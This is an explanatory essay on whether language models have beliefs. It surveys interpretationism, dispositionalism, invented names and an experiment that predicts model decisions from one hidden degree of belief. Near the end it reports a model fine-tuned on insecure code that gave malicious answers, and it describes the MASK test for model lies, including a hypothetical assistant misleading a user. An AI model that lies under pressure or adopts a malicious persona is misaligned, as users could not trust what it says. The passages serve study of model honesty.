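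The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to apply but has little power, because we can't tell when the apple has the desire except by watching it fall. If we say that a friend bought coffee because she wanted some, we can also predict that she will stop after a few cups and want more tomorrow. A description of her in terms of cell biology would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to decide whether to offer her a cup.

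An explanation can be good overall and still fail in places. People have beliefs even though beliefs and desires don't explain why they shiver or make slips of the tongue. But treating something as a believer doesn't make it one. An ancient animist may have been satisfied that the apple wanted to fall, but he was wrong because his explanation was poor.

### Dispositions to act and feel

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel classes interpretationism as a kind of superficialism because it makes belief depend on facts near the surface. His own version of superficialism is a form of dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. He counts conscious experience as part of the surface, along with behaviour and the tendency to draw conclusions.

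For example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted when she sees them and think less of the taste of anyone who buys a pair. These dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. She may say nothing to a friend who is proud of a new pair, or wear some to put off an unwanted suitor.

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in the pattern of what she does and feels. Someone with a very different brain could be just as extraverted. If a person has only part of the pattern that goes with a belief, Schwitzgebel treats the case as in between believing and not believing.

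### Why inner sentences would not decide the matter

Fodor thought that belief requires an inner sentence. Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought that if memory contains no separate states for separate propositions, people have no beliefs. These opposing positions both make belief depend on what is inside the head. If superficialism is right, belief does not depend on this, so reduction and replacement both fail.

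Schwitzgebel imagines an alien whose insides are as unlike ours as they could be. It sees an online advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, exclaims something in its own language and thinks less of anyone who wears them. It would buy a pair only as a joke. Most of us would say that it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. A contrasting case is someone built just like us inside who has no tendency to avoid the garment, criticise it or agree with people who do. We would say that she doesn't find it hideous, even if a neuroscientist found an inner sentence meaning that it is.

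He also has a practical argument. Suppose we said that only people with the usual inner architecture "believe" things, and that everyone else merely "schmelieves" them. Your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and your friend Jordan schmelieves it. When you shop for their birthdays, you will want a word for what they have in common, and you will need the same word for new acquaintances, whose architecture you don't know. We would soon be using that word everywhere we now use "believe".

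On this view, the experiments on binding and editing show how a language model produces its behaviour, but not whether it believes anything. They are still evidence of how the model would behave in untested cases. For example, someone who knew about the shortcut in Wu and colleagues' network could have predicted that the network would do badly on much shorter or longer programs.

A reductionist can reply that the ordinary idea of belief involves more than fitting behaviour. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko thinks that people ordinarily take beliefs to be stored inner causes, and that if there are no such causes, we should revise the concept, though we could still say that people believe things. Schwitzgebel answers that people ordinarily think of belief both as an inner cause and as a pattern of behaviour, and that we can keep the more useful idea. This is a reasonable recommendation about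 how to use a word, but it doesn't refute Fodor. In humans, the behaviour and whatever produces it have always occurred together, so people have never had to choose which of them the word "belief" refers to.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. For that hour it would talk as intelligently as a person, but the people who compiled the conversations would have done all the thinking in advance. Block concluded that the right behaviour is not enough for intelligence, and the same objection applies to belief.

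Lederman and Mahowald consider ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that they describe as a lookup table. Someone who talked to it for an hour might conclude that it had beliefs. An interpretationist can say that this person is mistaken, because the hypothesis that ELIZA is a lookup table better predicts its behaviour, including its blunders.

This reply works for ELIZA because ELIZA soon blunders. Block's machine makes no such mistakes within the hour, and its table would be far too large for anyone to use to predict what it does. By the three criteria, the hypothesis that it has beliefs might well be the best one. If so, an interpretationist must either accept that the machine has beliefs or add a condition about how a believer works inside, which means giving up the claim that behaviour is enough. Some would accept that the machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel notes that on a purely behavioural view even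 a block of balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted as a believer does, though presumably no such block is physically possible. His own view allows another answer, because a machine that experiences nothing has only part of the pattern.

No real language model could be a table of this kind. A model that recognises 50,000 words and pieces of words has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 pieces, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model with billions of weights therefore has to generalise. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that Othello-GPT did so. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when researchers removed every game that began with one of them from the training data, the network handled those games as well as the others. Block's objection therefore gives little reason to deny that a particular language model has beliefs, though it is a serious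 objection to the claim that belief consists in behaviour.

### Attributing too much

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, observe that a view as permissive as Dennett's might count simple chatbots and chess computers as believers. Lederman and Mahowald are not troubled by attributing beliefs to simple creatures. On many theories, not only interpretationism, spiders and fish have beliefs, and saying so doesn't imply that they are conscious or clever.

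The three criteria exclude the apple and ELIZA, for which other explanations work better, but probably not the chess computer. An interpretationist can make this easier to accept by attributing to the computer only beliefs about chess. On this view, however, we learn less from hearing that a machine believes something. We would still have to ask whether it understands us and whether it would be wrong to switch it off.

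A theory can also attribute too few beliefs. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against what they believe. Grzankowski and colleagues read Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum as making this discomfort part of what belief is. On that view, an agent that represented the world and reasoned about it, but felt no such discomfort, might have no beliefs. We would need a reason to think that the discomfort is essential to belief and not just a fact about humans.

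### Explaining why the behaviour occurs

In *Against Dispositionalism* (2018), Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also object that a scientific account of belief has to describe the architecture that produces our behaviour. If believing that the museum is closed on Mondays is just being disposed to stay away on Mondays and to say that it is shut, then it seems uninformative to say that a tourist stayed away because she believed it, since this doesn't tell us what gives her the disposition.

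Schwitzgebel replies that we often explain things by dispositions. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile is informative, since a tough glass might also have broken if someone had hit it hard enough. He does not object to research on architecture, but thinks it yields a science of humans or mammals, not an account of belief in general. Personality psychologists also describe patterns of behaviour, and they are not usually considered unscientific for doing so.

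The objection is strongest when it concerns why the dispositions go together. The tourist avoids the museum on Mondays, warns her friends and assumes the café is shut. When she reads a notice announcing new hours, all of this changes at once. Fodor explained this by positing a single inner state that causes all of these dispositions. A superficialist can agree that people have such a state and still deny that belief consists in having it. The dispute is then about whether "belief" names the pattern or its usual cause, and research on humans can't settle that, because humans have both.

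### Belief without the question of consciousness

Since Schwitzgebel counts experience as part of belief, he thinks that a machine without any could be an in-between case at best. He expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. Meanwhile people will want to talk about what these systems know and think, so he introduces the term "belief*", pronounced with an asterisk if one can manage it. Like Chalmers's quasi-belief, it leaves consciousness out. Roughly, a language model believes* something if:

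- it consistently says so when asked
- it often says so when the point is relevant to something else
- it rarely denies it or claims not to know
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it, or is ready to, when they matter to what it is writing
- all of this is fairly stable unless the model receives evidence against it.

Schwitzgebel thought the models of early 2025 generally failed these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes told him that waffles are better than eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. The models did much better on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Developers have since released far more capable models, so his examples are better as illustrations of the conditions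 than as evidence about current systems.

He expects that people will be unable to avoid describing robots as having beliefs. For example, a nursing robot leaves some pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty, says that the pills are supposed to be there and starts to search. We would naturally say that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer. He suggests that in time people will forget the asterisk and the meaning of "belief" will shift to cover such cases.

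In Marta's conversation, the assistant meets most of the conditions for believing* that the museum is closed on Mondays. If we count Joel's conversation too, it fails the first and third conditions.

### Names that a model invents

Lederman and Mahowald offer an argument, based on language, that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They begin with the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are cultural technologies that pass on what people have written, as libraries and printing presses do. A photocopier doesn't need beliefs for its copy of the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" to be about Shakespeare, because a person wrote the original.

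They show that this idea can cover a good deal of new text. A program that replaces the name in a sentence with another at random might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, since people supplied both the words and the form of the sentence. Language models also take their words from human writing and combine them in ways that depend on that writing being intelligible.

Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person and give true facts about them under a made-up name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although no one whose writing was in the training data had called him that. On a standard theory, a person who introduces a new name must intend it to refer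 to someone. If the model had such an intention, the case is easy to explain. Otherwise, human intentions must have entered somewhere else, and Lederman and Mahowald doubt each of the four possibilities:

- People may have rated the model's answers in training. But models without such training could probably do the task as well.
- The developers may have intended its words to refer. But another team could build the same model merely to measure how probable sentences are.
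- The user who wrote the prompt may have intended it. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- Readers may supply the meaning, as the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021. But if frogs evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and made it only on nights when rain was on its way, people could learn the next day's weather from it, and the croak still wouldn't be an English word.

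Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that invented names should make us somewhat more confident that models have beliefs and intentions. One can avoid this conclusion by denying that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, and they have some sympathy with this option. It is also unclear whether the model picked out Robespierre before it wrote the name, as a person would, or wrote the name first and then added facts until they fitted one man. In the second case, it would be odd to say that the model introduced the name intending to refer to him.

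### Whether models are stable enough

Lederman and Mahowald also argue directly from prediction. If we tell a model that someone called Lu is a professor of French history and ask about Lu, it may say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict these answers more easily by supposing that the model believes what we told it than by examining its weights. This can also work for facts the model invents. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, we could not explain them by supposing that it had these beliefs. If its answers about everything were that inconsistent, an interpretationist would say that it had no beliefs.

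The argument therefore depends on how stable models' outputs are. To assess whether a model has beliefs and desires, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether it represents the world and whether it has robust dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but leave the second question open. To predict an action, we need to know what someone wants as well as what they believe, so a model's output must be stable enough for us to explain it as the pursuit of goals. In 2024 they thought models' behaviour in games suggested planning of this kind, but that the data were not decisive.

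Cappelen and Dever reached a much bolder conclusion in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", which can know, believe, desire and wonder. They start from what users notice, such as ChatGPT answering questions, rather than from a theory of the mind. They argue that something that answers a question must have understood it, that it knows the answer if it answers well, and that whatever knows something also believes it. Grzankowski and colleagues add that Cappelen and Dever take no position on consciousness.

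We usually reason this way about people, and it is fair to ask why machines should have to meet a higher standard. But the first step is difficult to establish, because something can answer a question with or without understanding it. A station's departure board answers the question of when the next train leaves without understanding anything, and everyone agrees that ChatGPT answers questions in at least that sense. A sceptic will not grant that it does so in the sense that requires understanding. To show that it does, Cappelen and Dever need evidence that its answers fit together with the rest of its behaviour in ways that a departure board's do not.

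### Attempts to explain the beliefs away

Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, examine two common arguments that models have no mental states. In one, critics point out that models often fail when someone slightly changes a task they had apparently mastered. Similarly, we suspect that a student has memorised the answers if she does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but fails everyone else's.

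But a failure can have other causes. Models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than letter by letter. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon at the hospital says, "That boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many say "two", although the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. Isolated mistakes therefore don't show that a model lacks a mental state, but Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against one.

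The other argument appeals to how models work or how developers train them, for example to predict the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues, including Shevlin, make his point that such an explanation need not rule out one that mentions beliefs. When a model completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it predicts a word, and it may do so by drawing the conclusion. The critic's explanation is also not clearly better, because it fits anything a model might write and so doesn't help us predict what the model will write.

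They allow that the argument may succeed against a model's reports of conscious experience, because the model learned from many human descriptions of such experience. Belief leaves more to explain, though a critic might point out that the model also learned from the writing of people who had beliefs. The words "I am in pain" can be copied from others, but nobody had already written the particular plan in which Marta meets her friend on Monday somewhere other than the museum café and goes to the museum on Tuesday. Since the model couldn't copy that plan, something in the model has to make its parts agree.

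Grzankowski and colleagues think we can attribute beliefs to models that satisfy some plausible, undemanding account of belief. Their main example is Fodor's account, which requires an inner state with the right content and causes rather than just fitting behaviour. So one can reject both debunking arguments and still doubt that behaviour is enough.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

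Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretationist's test into an experiment. They asked whether a single hidden degree of belief could predict how a model would answer many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Medicine: does this patient, from a United States health survey, have chronic kidney disease?
- The party game Werewolf: is this player secretly a werewolf, judging by what another player has seen and heard?
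- Social science: in this survey experiment, was the average response higher in condition A than in condition B?

They asked each model for 16 outputs on every case. Three were judgements of likelihood: a number, a point on a five-point scale and a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The remaining 12 presented four levels of risk in three different ways. For example, these instructions all amount to the same thing for someone who cares only about the average result:

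- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Treat a missed case as four times as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- Decide whether to take a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that for each case the model has a degree of belief z between 0 and 1. They linked it to each yes-or-no decision by the formula

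logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z),

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The numbers a and b belong to the question, not to the case. They estimated a and b from one set of cases, then turned to new cases, worked out z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

Suppose that z is 0.7, a is 0 and b is 2. The logit of 0.7 is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Doubling this gives 1.69, and the probability whose logit is 1.69 is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.69)), or about 0.84. The model should therefore say yes 84 per cent of the time. The slope b shows how firmly the decision follows the belief:

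| Degree of belief z | Chance of "yes" if b = 0.5 | Chance of "yes" if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 0.5 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.7 | 60 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 0.9 | 75 per cent | 99 per cent |

A single number could encode almost any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough, so Smolin and Wilder required b to be positive. This means that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely, as it should if z is a degree of belief. When they tried a more flexible curve, or gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, the predictions hardly improved.

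They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They inferred z from the judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for less capable models, and broadly improved with general ability. The strong models' decisions came close to switching from no to yes at a definite degree of belief, while the weak models' decisions shifted towards yes slowly and noisily, as in the middle column of the table.

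A harder test was to predict kinds of question that the formula had never been fitted to. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one formula for all the decisions that came with set terms:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)].

Here τ is the probability at which the instructions tell the model to start saying yes. If α is 0, β is 2 and the model's degree of belief is 0.3, it should say yes about 75 per cent of the time when τ is 20 per cent, but only 42 per cent of the time when τ is a third. Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β to two of the three ways of presenting a risk and predicted answers to the third, such as the bets. They then did the same with two of the three domains, and finally did both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less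 accurate than in the first test.

The way the researchers framed the question also affected weaker models' decisions. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could reflect caution about risk rather than inconsistency. A model that calls an event 60 per cent likely but refuses a bet on it at two to one may still have a degree of belief that guides all its answers, without using it as a probability.

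These results help settle what Goldstein and Levinstein left open, at least for one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all the results but deny that they are evidence of belief, since they show only that attributing beliefs is useful for prediction. Smolin and Wilder also warn against assuming that models form or revise these states as people do. A sceptic might add that a calculator programmed to estimate the risk of kidney disease and compare it with a threshold would do perfectly in the medical domain, yet hardly anyone would say it believed the patient was ill. Unlike the calculator, the language models also made judgements about werewolves and survey experiments that fitted the same formula. But agreement among answers to a single question is only part of what Schwitzgebel requires even for belief*, since his conditions also cover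 whether a model draws further conclusions from what it believes*.

### Which entity holds the belief

An interpretationist has to say whose behaviour the beliefs are supposed to explain. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates, which give different answers about Marta and Joel:

| Candidate | What it is | Marta's assistant and Joel's |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One set of weights | One inconsistent believer |
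| Physical instance | The hardware running the model | Possibly several believers within each conversation |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | Two believers |
| Thread | One conversation, even if the model changes partway | Two believers |
| Persona | A stable character that the model adopts | Perhaps one, if the same character answers both |

Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate, partly because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different conversations. Hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers favours the thread, while Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a stronger candidate.

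Their reason is that a model carries more from word to word than the text. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. A feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began the new line, and it steered the line towards that word. If a different model took over halfway through, it would receive the words so far but not this state, and might end the line differently. Beckmann and Butlin would count two minds in that conversation, where Chalmers counts one. If a company switched Marta to a new model after her plan was finished, the new model would read that the museum was closed on Mondays, but whatever had made the first model say so would be gone.

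Personas complicate this further. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, as though it had taken on an evil character. Other researchers found activation patterns that control these character changes. According to Beckmann and Butlin, work by Lampinen and colleagues in 2026 suggests that the pattern that marks a claim as true or false also depends on the persona. A truth probe may therefore show what the current character takes to be true, and there may be no further fact about what the model itself believes.

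Smolin and Wilder measured part of this. As reported earlier, a model's probability for a case depends partly on the reasoning it has just written. In a further experiment, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per domain 20 separate times, and collected all 16 answers after each stretch of reasoning. They then predicted some of these answers from others that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Answers that followed different reasoning usually still helped, so instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs. Answers that followed the same reasoning were generally better predictors, and sometimes much better, so an instance also has beliefs of its own. An interpretationist can accept both results and attribute general knowledge to the model and more specific judgements to the conversation.

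### Testing for lies

The MASK test, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates honesty from accuracy. Testers first ask a model a question neutrally, to find out what it believes, and then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. If the second statement contradicts the first answer, they count it as a lie. If the model gives the same false answer both times, they count it as mistaken but not dishonest. Smolin and Wilder point out that the test presupposes that models have beliefs that testers can elicit.

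Smolin and Wilder's results support this for the most capable models. When they asked such a model for a probability, that one answer had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all its other answers together. For weak models a single answer was a much poorer guide, so a contradiction between two answers may show only that the model has no settled view. But they gave their models no reason to mislead anyone, so the experiment doesn't show that the belief a model reports when asked neutrally still guides its decisions under pressure.

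The two halves of the test also take place in different conversations. If beliefs belong to instances, the instance that answered neutrally and the one that made the false statement may have believed different things. If beliefs belong to personas, prompting the model to play a dishonest salesman may produce a character with different beliefs.

Superficialism adds a difficulty, because sincerely saying something is part of the evidence for believing it. When Joel's assistant says that the museum is open on Mondays, its statement is evidence against its believing that the museum is closed, unless the rest of its behaviour shows that it had a reason to mislead him. Developers could investigate by copying Joel's conversation up to just before the answer, then asking one copy for the probability that the museum is open on Monday, offering another a bet on it and asking a third to plan a visit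 for someone else. If all three treated the museum as closed, and Joel's assistant had something to gain by sending him there on the wrong day, an interpretationist would have good grounds for calling its answer a lie.
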